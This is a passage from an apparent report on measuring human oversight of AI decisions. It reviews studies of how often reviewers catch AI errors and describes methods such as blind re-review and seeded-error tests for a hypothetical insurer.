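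Inside the company, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. This fall is ambiguous, as a low override rate is. Claude's success rate on internal users' hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which suggests that the agent had improved, although Claude itself classified which sessions succeeded. The fall is consistent with the rising interruption rate, because that rate is counted per turn and compares users with different levels of experience, not the same company over time.

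The study also examined tool calls in requests from customers who build their own products on Claude. A tool call is a single action an agent takes through other software, such as running code or sending a message. A person appeared to be involved in 73 per cent of these calls overall, but the share fell from 87 per cent for the simplest work to 67 per cent for highly complex work. As with the insurer's large claims, the average alone doesn't show where people are least involved.

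### Who decides what in a coding session

Approvals and interruptions show how closely someone supervises, but not who made the choices. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines this in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It also separated planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, from execution decisions, such as which files to change.

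On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions. Merging these into one figure would be a mistake because the result would depend on the mix of decisions in a session. The user's share would be 45 per cent in a session with equal numbers of both, but 30 per cent in one with four execution decisions for every planning decision, even though the user had the same control over the plan.

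The names of the two kinds of decision don't always reflect their importance. Choosing which command to run is an execution decision, but the wrong command can delete a customer's records. An organisation that uses this method should therefore also mark decisions of either kind that are hard to reverse.

The study found that how much Claude did between instructions varied with who made the decisions. Claude took about eight actions per turn when the user made over 80 per cent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80 per cent of the planning decisions. It also took more actions per prompt when the user was an expert in the task (about 12) than when the user was a novice (about five). More activity by the AI is therefore weak evidence that the person has lost control.

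The study covers only interactive sessions. Anthropic acknowledges that non-interactive use, in which nobody exchanges messages with the agent, makes up a substantial share of activity. People presumably make a smaller share of the decisions in that kind of use, so the 70 and 20 per cent figures shouldn't be applied to all use of Claude Code.

### The Economic Index over time

The Economic Index provides the longest public series on delegation. It sorts conversations into "automation", where people hand over a task with little further input, and "augmentation", where they learn, refine work with Claude or ask for feedback. In the first edition, augmentation accounted for 57 per cent and automation for 43 per cent, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025).

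The January 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) gives slightly different figures for January 2025, with augmentation at 56 per cent and automation at 41. By August 2025, automation had overtaken augmentation on Claude.ai, the company's consumer product, by about 49 per cent to 47 (calculated by subtracting the later changes that the edition reports). In November, augmentation led again, by 52 per cent to 45. The share of "directive" conversations, in which the user gives an instruction and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth, rose from 27 per cent in January to 39 in August, then fell to 32 in November.

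Someone who saw only the first two dates would have predicted a rapid handover to AI. Anthropic still believes the underlying trend is towards automation but says the August spike overstated its speed. It suggests that new features, including file creation and memory between conversations, may have encouraged people to collaborate more with the AI. If so, a product update changed the mix without users deliberately choosing how much to delegate, much as the insurer's model update did.

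By February 2026, augmentation on Claude.ai had risen slightly to 53 per cent, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. However, the Claude.ai figures miss some of the growth in automation. Anthropic reports that coding was moving from collaborative use on Claude.ai to more automated workflows that run through its programming interface (API), which the Claude.ai figures don't cover. An employer that measures only its chat assistant would miss the same kind of shift.

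Automation in the API figures fell sharply in February, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how workflows are classified. That is plausible, because coding agents had filled the data with small fragments of larger jobs, but it means the fall may be weak evidence of any change in how much people delegated.

The newest edition, from June 2026, samples continuously, whereas earlier editions each sampled a single week, and its text gives no overall split between automation and augmentation. The comparable series therefore ends in February. The index also can't be converted into the five levels of AI involvement, because it counts a request to "translate this document" as automation whether the user publishes the translation unread or has a colleague check every line.

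### What a provider's data cannot show

That difficulty affects everything an AI provider can measure. If the insurer's claims system ran on Claude, Anthropic might see the model call a payment tool, but it would not see a supervisor at the insurer check the payment queue an hour later and cancel some payments. Anthropic acknowledges that people may later review the actions of an agent that appears autonomous. It also can't tell whether some actions were real. Several of the riskiest clusters of activity looked like security tests, and Anthropic could not confirm that the financial trades Claude ordered took place.

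The estimates can also overstate human involvement, because an AI assigned the labels. In a sample that Anthropic checked by hand, Claude's labels were nearly always right when they indicated no human involvement, but they sometimes indicated a person where there was none. For example, when an agent processes a claimant's email, the text includes a person's words even though no person is directing the work. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

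The true figure depends on the size of this error. If the classifier never missed a real person but wrongly found one in a fifth of the calls that had none, the reported 73 per cent would correspond to a true figure of about 66 per cent. The one-fifth is invented, but an organisation could measure its own classifier's error rate.

The sample also favours jobs with many steps. Anthropic drew it from individual tool calls, so an agent that edited files 200 times had 200 chances to be sampled, while an agent that approved a loan in a single step had one. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. The figures therefore describe the volume of agent activity better than the range of decisions that agents affect. They also come from one provider's customers.

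An organisation measuring its own mix has two advantages over the provider. It can link each AI output to the case number and see what happened to the customer, and its staff can usually read the cases, which Anthropic's privacy rules prevent its researchers from doing. If it uses AI to assign the levels, people should label a few hundred of the same cases and compare the results. Whenever it changes the labelling model, it should also use the new model to relabel an earlier quarter. Otherwise, it could mistake a change in the labelling for a change in how much it delegates.

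## What studies show about human review of AI output

In the insurer's fourth quarter, 56,000 claims went to handlers. The company can't tell from its records how many of the AI's mistakes they caught, but researchers can measure how often reviewers catch errors by using cases with known answers or by planting errors. In several experiments, reviewers let a large share of the wrong outputs through, although a study of child-welfare workers was more encouraging.

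### Doctors and a failing AI system

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice an AI system getting worse. Their 48 participants listened to recorded heart sounds and used AI recommendations to help classify each as normal or abnormal. The article describes all of them as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors.

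The researchers told participants that the system had reached 96 per cent accuracy in earlier tests. Each participant then worked through four blocks of ten recordings. The AI was right about nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had broken.

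Participants classified 81 per cent of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58 per cent in the last. Every AI recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58 per cent of the AI's errors. Random guessing would have caught about 50 per cent.

Half of the participants classified each recording before seeing the AI's recommendation, and the accuracy of these first answers did not fall significantly across the blocks. In the last three blocks, participants' final answers were less accurate than these unassisted answers, so by the end some people were evidently changing correct answers to agree with a system that was always wrong.

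Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Participants' confidence in their own classifications fell sooner than their trust in the AI. The researchers tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the system. A workplace reviewer who reacted this way would have no reason to report a fault.

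The trial took place in a quiet room, with no patient to examine and no other work to do. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results, though the steady first answers make tiredness unlikely to explain the whole decline. The researchers also can't separate the effect of the mismatched images from that of the wrong recommendations in the last block.

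Adding a person didn't help even when the AI worked well. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, participants were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 90 per cent. Similarly, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of earlier experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The heart-sound trial adds evidence about what happens when the AI's quality changes during use, as it can for an insurer whose vendor updates a model.

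### How much experience helps

More experienced reviewers catch more errors, according to a study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to diagnostic categories, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

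| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is the catch rate. The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so an organisation that looked only at those cases would not have seen how much the groups differed in resisting wrong suggestions. The very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many errors as the inexperienced ones, but they still missed over half. These percentages don't transfer directly to real mammography, because the suggestions were simulated and a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would probably not stay in clinical use for long.

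Reviewers also need to recognise when they can't judge a case and should pass it to someone else. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. Participants answered difficult questions and could always decline to respond. According to IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*, the questions concerned small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and the researchers picked ones that the AI nearly always got wrong.

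In the first experiment, people working alone declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, compared with 6 per cent for people who could consult the AI. In a replication, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. Across the experiments, people working alone answered 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly and people with AI answered 9.2 per cent correctly, yet those with AI were far more confident. The effect also appeared when the advice was on the screen without anyone asking for it, like a recommendation that a handler sees on opening a claim.

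The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and its participants answered film trivia, with no professional duty to check anything. It still suggests that an organisation shouldn't treat a small number of referrals as proof that reviewers find their cases easy.

### Overriding often without stopping discrimination

Reviewers can also reject AI recommendations often and still fail to prevent harm. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Most of the team work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

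The researchers recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants", who added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals then chose between 12 pairs of applicants, as either employers or lenders, and earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Some decided alone, while others received grades from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

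The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, and followed neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. An insurer whose handlers rejected 45 per cent of AI recommendations would probably conclude that they were checking carefully.

The recommendations still influenced the results. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. A weak but consistent influence can change who gets hired across thousands of decisions, even if no single reviewer appears to be copying the AI.

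Gaudeul and colleagues attribute the behaviour to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. People overrode the fair AI partly to favour the applicants they already preferred, and followed the generic AI more often when its recommendations matched their preferences. Algorithm aversion and automation bias need different remedies. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical might help a radiologist who accepts too much AI output, but it could lead a prejudiced recruiter to override fair recommendations more often.

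The stakes were low: recruiters earned about €6 on average, and choosing between pairs on a screen is simpler than hiring someone. However, the participants came from the relevant professions and 55 per cent often used decision-support software at work, so they were more like real reviewers than the usual volunteers are.

### Written reasons and agreement

Many AI systems now write a paragraph explaining each recommendation. A field experiment led by researchers at Harvard Business School suggests that these explanations can make reviewers more likely to follow the recommendations, even though in principle they give reviewers something to check.

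For *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. They asked 72 experts and 156 other screeners to decide which of 48 entries to a health competition should advance to the next round. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, assigned at random: no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or such a recommendation with written reasons.

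Screeners with either form of AI were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those without it. The written reasons made no difference when the AI failed an entry on an objective criterion, which a screener could check against the application. On subjective criteria, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons. Experts and non-experts behaved alike, although the researchers counted anyone affiliated with MIT Solve, including financial sponsors, as an expert.

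The researchers' findings on whether AI improved decisions have changed over time. Their later conference paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions and reports that screening was better with AI recommendations than without AI, and that adding reasons to the recommendations did not improve it further. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. In that version, the reasons also led screeners to reject more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The two versions differ on whether AI with reasons is better than no AI, but in both, the reasons increased compliance without making decisions better than a recommendation alone did.

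Wright quotes the researchers as explaining that narratives work by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". A reviewer may treat the narrative as evidence that somebody has already checked the case. But a language model generates both its recommendation and its reasons as plausible text, so the reasons are not a record of how it reached the result.

Some screeners also showed signs of scrutinising the AI's output. Those who clicked more while considering a failure on objective grounds were more likely to override it, particularly when the AI had given reasons. This correlation doesn't establish that checking led to the overrides, because people who already doubted a recommendation may have clicked around to support their view. For the insurer, the difference between the two kinds of criteria is probably the most useful result. A handler can check whether a policy covers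 flooding, but she has much less to check when the AI writes that a claimant's account "lacks consistency".

### Low-scoring job candidates in the UK

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, examined employers' use of automated recruitment tools in its 2026 review. *Meaningful human involvement*, part of that review, reports that most of the employers believed their tools only supported decisions. They said that hiring managers had to look at the tools' scores, usually on a dashboard, and select candidates by hand.

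The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, often found evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In one case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but she concentrates on the greens, may review some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. In the ICO's view, she has rubber-stamped the red candidates' rejections, which makes them solely automated decisions under UK law.

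Two applicants for the same job can therefore receive different kinds of decision, even though a log would show the manager's click in both cases.

The pattern also makes wrongful rejections hard to notice. The manager may find out at the interview that the tool wrongly gave a weak candidate a green score, but she will never meet a strong candidate who wrongly got a red one. She will learn that the tool sometimes overrates people but see no sign that it underrates them. Together with the Harvard result on rejected entries, this is a good reason to calculate the catch rate for refusals separately.

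The ICO found that review often didn't happen in practice, but it did not measure how many red candidates deserved a better score, and its page doesn't give the number of employers involved. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37 per cent of 1,000 UK recruitment and human resources professionals reported automating rejections entirely. A vendor's survey is weaker evidence than an inspection, but its result is consistent with the ICO's findings.

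### Call screeners who overrode wrong scores

The best-known evidence that review can work comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied it in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). The hotline's screeners decided which reports to investigate, with the help of a risk score that software calculated from public records. A fault in the software made it show some wrong scores. The screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

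These screeners had information that the score didn't contain. They knew what the caller had alleged, and they could look up the family's history. If the risk score was low but the caller had described a serious injury, they could see the conflict. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, by contrast, saw only the characteristics that the AI had graded. They could disagree with the grades, but they had no other facts to check them against.

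The screeners also did this work every day and had made such decisions before the tool existed. The researchers did not vary any of these conditions, so the study can't establish which mattered most. A lower rate of agreement with wrong scores also doesn't mean that the screeners caught all of them.

Other evidence of successful review is more anecdotal. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions drivers who took over from autonomous cars in dangerous situations and the millions of people who have spotted factual errors by ChatGPT. In both examples, people had information that didn't come from the AI, either a view of the road or knowledge of the subject. The examples also include only successes that somebody noticed, since the factual errors that ChatGPT's users missed went unrecorded.

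### Separating the causes of failed review

An organisation whose reviewers miss errors needs to know why, because extra time won't help someone who has nothing to check the output against. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on a framework with four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which exhaustion can remove), and the motivation to do the job properly. The studies give uneven evidence about how workplaces fall short of these requirements.

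**Too little time.** UK hiring managers faced large numbers of applications, which gave them a practical reason to skip the reds. In four small workshops, Faas and colleagues gave people 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. Having enough time doesn't guarantee effective review, however. Participants in the heart-sound trial could replay each recording as often as they liked, and they still followed many wrong recommendations.

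The contrast between the call screeners and the Joint Research Centre's professionals suggests that reviewers do better with evidence from outside the AI, but the two groups did different jobs in different countries, so the comparison can't settle the matter. The doctors in the heart-sound trial also had the recording itself, and many still deferred to the AI. Independent information may help only when reviewers trust their own reading of it.

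The problem is likely to be worse with AI agents, which may take many steps before anyone sees a result. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to describe three ways of overseeing agents. People can set an agent's task and permissions in advance, watch it work, or reconstruct afterwards what it did. All three are necessary, but each has limits. An agent can act quickly across many systems, so a small mistake may spread before the person watching understands it.

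When AI errors are rare, careless review is hard to detect. If a handler reviews 40 claims a day and the AI is wrong about one in 100, she will see a wrong recommendation about twice a week. She could approve everything without reading it and still be right 99 per cent of the time, so her manager would struggle to distinguish her from a careful colleague. Research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, presented in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, reaches the related conclusion that as AI becomes more reliable, organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee it.

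The experiments provide little direct evidence on how well reviewers catch rare errors, because the AI's errors were so common. The AI was wrong in at least a tenth of cases in every block of the heart-sound trial, and in nearly a third of the mammograms after the opening run. Reviewers who rarely see an error may be less alert than these participants were, and so catch a smaller share of errors. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent accept 93 per cent of permission prompts, but this figure doesn't show how many of the accepted requests they should have refused.

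**Reviewers without authority** to change a result can't correct it, however well they review it. But participants in the experiments described here could reject any recommendation, so a lack of authority doesn't explain the weaknesses in their review. The call screeners had less freedom, because they sometimes needed a supervisor's approval, yet they still tended to resist wrong scores. Review can therefore still work with an approval step, provided that the supervisor is willing to listen.

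In follow-up interviews, 13 of the Joint Research Centre's participants saw their role as representing their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. They put the company's interests ahead of fairness when the two conflicted. They also received no feedback on whether their decisions had been right, so they couldn't make a case for overriding the AI more or less often. The interviews show how reviewers think about disagreement, but the researchers did not test what happens when reviewers are penalised for it.

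Marcoccia and colleagues tested the opposite arrangement in three experiments, paying people for correct answers, penalising wrong ones, and giving nothing for declining to answer. With these incentives, people sought and followed the AI's advice less, answered more accurately, and declined more often, though still far less often than people without AI. Incentives therefore affect how much people rely on AI. A company that measures handlers by claims closed per hour, and questions them only when they override the AI, probably pushes them towards accepting its errors.

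### What happened when researchers tried remedies

The heart-sound trial assigned half of its participants to decide before they saw the AI's answer, which makes reviewers think about the case for themselves, and found no overall benefit. In the last block, the people who judged first caught 52 per cent of the errors, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the recommendation immediately. With 24 people in each group, that gap is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but the trial does not support judging first as a reliable fix.

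Earlier research was more favourable. In *To trust or to think* (2021), which Schlicker and colleagues cite, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported that techniques of this kind could reduce over-reliance on AI. The results may depend on the task or on how much people trust their own first answer. Whatever its effect on over-reliance, the procedure also records what the reviewer thought before the AI influenced her. An insurer that kept both answers could count how often handlers changed a right decision to a wrong one. Schlicker and colleagues also suggest that judging first may help to preserve doctors' skills, though it takes extra time.

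**Explanations.** Studies of several kinds of system suggest that explanations are not a reliable safeguard. In the Harvard experiment, GPT-4's written reasons made people more likely to agree with it but did not improve their decisions over a bare recommendation. The Joint Research Centre's professionals saw how the AI had graded each characteristic, so those using the generic AI could see that an applicant had gained points for being a man, but the discrimination still affected their decisions. The Parliament Magazine article describes another experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice with it.

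These results don't justify removing all explanations. If an explanation cites the policy clause that excludes a claim, the handler can check it in a minute, but a fluent summary of why the claim looks weak gives her little to check before she agrees with it. The Harvard screeners behaved differently on objective and subjective criteria, which is consistent with this distinction, though the experiment did not compare these two kinds of explanation.

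**Training.** The experiments above did not compare trained reviewers with untrained ones. The manager in the ICO's case study had learned that she should review every score but didn't, so instruction alone can fail when the workload discourages people from following it. The radiologists' results show a benefit from years of practice, which a short course can't reproduce. Training might help more if it addressed specific gaps. The Joint Research Centre's participants asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on the results. An insurer could provide both by showing handlers past claims that the AI got wrong.

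**A second reader.** None of these experiments added another reviewer, but simple arithmetic shows what one could contribute. If each reader catches a share *c* of the errors, and they miss errors independently of each other, together they catch

1 − (1 − *c*)²

Two of the very experienced radiologists, each with a catch rate of 45.5 per cent, would have a combined rate of about 70 per cent if their misses were independent. However, readers who see the same persuasive recommendation will probably tend to miss the same cases. If they missed exactly the same ones, the combined rate would stay at 45.5 per cent. The benefit therefore depends on keeping the readers independent, which means hiding the AI's output and the first reader's decision from the second reader.

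**Monitoring across many cases.** Schlicker and colleagues also propose moving part of the job from individual doctors to hospitals or developers, who can use monitoring tools to track changes across large numbers of patients. A doctor sees only her own patients. Even a very attentive participant in their trial would have struggled to tell from ten recordings that the AI's accuracy had fallen from 60 to 50 per cent. The insurer's handlers have the same problem. If the AI's error rate rose from 5 to 10 per cent, a handler with 40 claims a day would see about two more wrong recommendations a day and might put them down to chance. Across the 56,000 claims that handlers decide in a quarter, the same rise would mean 2,800 more wrong recommendations.

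## Checking whether an organisation's own reviewers catch errors

The insurer can't learn from published experiments whether its own handlers catch errors, because its claims, software and working conditions differ from those in any study. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), describe two ways to find out. The insurer can use a checklist to confirm that reviewers have had training and have a stop button, or run an empirical test of whether they notice and correct wrong outputs. A checklist is cheap, but oversight can pass it without working. A test takes money and expertise, though the insurer can limit the cost by starting with simple arithmetic and then testing samples of claims.

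### Whether reviewers have enough time

In the fourth quarter, handlers spent 8,000 hours reviewing 56,000 claims, or about 8.6 minutes on each. The insurer timed several experienced handlers as they read the documents, checked the policy and compared both with the AI's recommendation, and found that a proper review takes 12 minutes. At that pace, handlers could review 40,000 claims in 8,000 hours and would need 11,200 hours to review all 56,000.

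Handlers must therefore be cutting some reviews short, and nobody has chosen which ones. *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, an opinion piece on the trade site Insurance Thought Leadership, describes how an insurer gets into this position. AI raises an operation's output from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000, while the review team stays the same size. The company starts reviewing a 10 per cent sample, later cuts it to 5 per cent, and can still truthfully say that it has a documented review process.

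The insurer could pay for another 3,200 hours, or it could review fewer claims and review them properly. If it reviews fewer, it should cover all 16,000 large claims, which would leave time for 24,000 of the 40,000 small ones. The AI's recommendations on the other 16,000 small claims would take effect without review, and the insurer should report those claims as decided by AI. That would raise AI's share of all claims from 44 to 60 per cent.

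Leaders may dislike the new figure, but the old one counted hurried clicks as human decisions. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EDPS, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, similarly advises organisations to presume that a process is automated where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations.

Whether reviewing fewer claims catches more errors depends on how much better handlers review when they have more time for each claim. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) predicts that at high volumes people will catch more errors by auditing a sample of what AI does within set limits than by approving every action. He presents this as an untested hypothesis. Suppose errors are equally common in all the insurer's claims, and handlers catch 30 per cent of them when they hurry through all 56,000.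 If they properly reviewed only 40,000 claims, they would have to catch more than 42 per cent of the errors in those claims to catch more overall. A slightly lower rate might still be worthwhile, because the unreviewed claims are all small.

The insurer also has to choose which small claims to review. It could start with every claim the AI proposes to refuse, since a wrongful refusal can leave somebody unable to repair their home, and then add those with low confidence scores. It should also pick some claims at random, perhaps 2,000 of the 24,000, from those the AI is confident about, because otherwise nobody would see its confident mistakes.

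*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the US food-assistance programme, supports this mixture. It compares reviewing only the cases that AI flags with reviewing some unflagged cases as well. The simulated AI could not detect some types of error. Even when it found all the others, only 21 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing flagged cases alone, compared with 27 when ordinary review also covered unflagged cases.

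### Comparing the override rate with the error rate

The insurer's log shows that handlers overrode 1,120 of the 56,000 recommendations, or 2 per cent. To interpret that figure, the insurer needs to know how many recommendations were wrong. It can estimate this by blind re-review, in which someone makes a second decision on a sample of cases without seeing the AI output or the first decision.

The organisation picks 1,000 of the claims at random and has experienced handlers decide them again, using the documents available at the time but without seeing the AI's recommendation, reasons or score. At 12 minutes each, this takes 200 hours. When the new decision differs from the AI's recommendation, a third person decides which is right, without knowing which came from the AI. This is needed because re-reviewers make mistakes too. If they got 4 per cent of claims wrong and nobody checked the disagreements,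 an AI with a true error rate of 5 per cent would appear to be wrong about 8.6 per cent of the time.

Suppose the re-review finds that 50 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong. The best estimate of the error rate is then 5 per cent, or 2,800 of the 56,000. The 95 per cent interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the sample, is about 3.8 to 6.5 per cent. Handlers made only 1,120 overrides, so on the best estimate they caught at most 40 per cent of the errors.

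The reviewers probably caught fewer errors than that, since some of their overrides will have been mistakes. The insurer can check by having someone re-decide the overridden claims blind as well. Suppose that 840 of the overrides were right and the other 280 replaced a correct recommendation with a wrong decision.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handler accepted the recommendation | 52,920 | 1,960 | 54,880 |
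| Handler overrode the recommendation | 280 | 840 | 1,120 |
| Total | 53,200 | 2,800 | 56,000 |

The catch rate is 30 per cent (840 of 2,800 errors). Handlers missed the other 1,960 errors and introduced 280 new ones, so 2,240 decisions are wrong after review. Review cut the error rate only from 5 per cent to 4. It removed a net 560 errors in 8,000 hours, or about 14 hours per error.

In the table, a handler who rejects a wrong recommendation always replaces it with the right outcome. In practice, the AI might undervalue a claim by $2,000 and the handler might add only $500. The log would show an override, but the claimant would still receive the wrong amount, so the insurer should count that error as missed.

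The override rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers catch errors, because a low rate can mean that staff aren't allowed to disagree. The EDPS describes an algorithm that Poland's public employment services used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers had the authority to override the algorithm, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

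A high override rate doesn't show that reviewers catch errors either. If handlers overrode 5 per cent of recommendations at random, their override rate would match the AI's error rate, but they would correct about 140 errors and overturn about 2,660 correct recommendations.

An override rate of zero is more informative. Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing, regardless of what is written in the process document. This argument only holds if the person has handled enough cases. With a 5 per cent error rate, a handler who has seen only 20 recommendations has a 36 per cent chance of having seen no wrong ones, while one who has seen 2,500 will have seen about 125 wrong ones.

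### Planting known errors

Blind re-review is a slow way to measure the catch rate because few claims contain errors. The 1,000 re-reviewed claims include only 50 wrong recommendations, of which handlers might have caught 15. A catch rate estimated from those 50 has a 95 per cent interval of 19 to 44 per cent, and finding 100 real errors would take about 400 hours. A seeded test is quicker because every test case contains a known error. The insurer places these cases among real ones and checks whether the reviewer finds the errors.

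The best source of realistic errors is the mistakes that re-review has already found. If the AI tends to undervalue water damage or misread a policy's start date, the seeded errors should include those mistakes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tested an AI model as the reviewer, planted figures from an out-of-date period, figures belonging to another company and numbers with two digits swapped, all of which look plausible until someone checks the source.

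Each test claim should contain only one error, and the documents should contain what a handler needs to find it. The AI's written reasons should support the wrong recommendation as fluently as they would in a real case. The set should include wrongful refusals as well as overpayments. Before using a claim, the insurer should ask an experienced handler to look for the error, to check that it can be found.

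The tests must not harm real claimants. The safest method is to copy closed claims, change the names and dates, and add the copies to the handlers' queues. The system blocks any payment or letter that a copy would trigger, and keeps the copies out of the insurer's statistics and the data it uses to train the AI. Planting a wrong recommendation in a live claim is riskier. The system has to reveal the test and restore the correct recommendation before anything reaches the claimant, and a technical fault could turn the test into a real error.

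If handlers catch 30 of 100 seeded errors, the 95 per cent interval for the catch rate is roughly 22 to 40 per cent. This is enough to show that they miss most errors of this kind, but the sample is too small to show a modest improvement, because a rise to 40 out of 100 in the next quarter could easily be chance. With 400 seeded errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 26 to 35 per cent.

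*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) points out that a seeded test measures only the kinds of error that the insurer plants. Handlers who find every swapped digit may still miss a misread policy clause. The insurer should therefore plant the errors it most needs handlers to find, and continue some blind re-review to discover errors that nobody thought to plant.

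### Airport security and "mystery shopping"

Airports have long tested their baggage screeners with seeded errors. Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-rays of some passengers' bags, typically 1 to 4 per cent. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether the image was a test. If it was, she examines the bag again without the added image. A screener who doesn't respond to a test image in time gets a message that she missed it (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

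The projected threats also give screeners practice. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, and a screener may never see a real bomb.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), examined almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on the projected images were also more likely to find the real items, so the scores reflect a useful skill. However, screeners found a smaller share of the real items, 79 per cent, than of the projected images. The insurer should likewise expect seeded tests to be better for comparing quarters than for estimating how many real errors handlers catch.

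The airport study also shows how many tests an organisation needs before it judges individuals. About 100 per screener were enough to roughly separate stronger from weaker performers, as long as the images were hard enough. Buser and colleagues recommend a higher standard of reliability when results have consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining. That standard took an average of 214 tests per screener to reach, and the ideal level took 481.

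If each of the insurer's handlers reviews 40 claims a day, the insurer has about 23 handlers, so 100 seeded errors a quarter would give each handler four or five. The insurer can use the results to find a problem with the team, but can learn almost nothing from them about any one handler. Giving each handler 100 seeded errors would take 2,300 a quarter, about 4 per cent of the claims they review, and 460 hours. Claims also differ from baggage, so the insurer would have to check whether 100 per handler was enough.

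The ICO's *Human review*, part of a toolkit for technical and compliance staff, lists a related exercise called "mystery shopping" as an option. The exercise involves giving deliberately misleading information "if the human disagrees with the AI". The description is brief, but one way to apply it would be to tell a handler who has rejected a wrong recommendation that the AI was right, and see whether she changes her mind. This would test whether she can stand by a correct judgement, which a seeded error alone doesn't test.

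Under the toolkit, organisations should also write down their sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerance for error. The insurer should do this before testing, because managers who have already seen a 30 per cent catch rate may be tempted to decide that it is acceptable.

### Hits and false alarms

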